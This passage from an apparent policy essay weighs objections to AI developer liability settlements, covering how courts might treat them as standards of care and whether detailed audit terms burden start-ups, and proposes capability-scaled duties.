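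They also argue that courts can use voluntary standards to decide what counts as reasonable care. If so, a published settlement with one developer might raise what judges expect of other developers. This could spread good practice, but companies that never signed a weak settlement might also use it to excuse their own weak practices.

The other objection is that detailed terms favor large companies. An audit program that costs $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $200 million a year. Kierans and colleagues reply that strict documentation rules for aviation software helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. But two companies make most of the world's large airliners, so aviation isn't a very reassuring example.

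A better reply is that a settlement binds only the company that signs it, so it normally raises costs for a large defendant and not for start-ups. The objection becomes stronger if the states copy Meta's clause and push the rest of the industry to accept the same terms. They could then base each company's duties on what its models can do. A start-up with a harmless writing tool would have very few duties, while one whose model could help make a biological weapon would need the full test, because the weapon would be just as dangerous whoever built the model. Public money or a fund financed by the largest developers could cover part of the cost.
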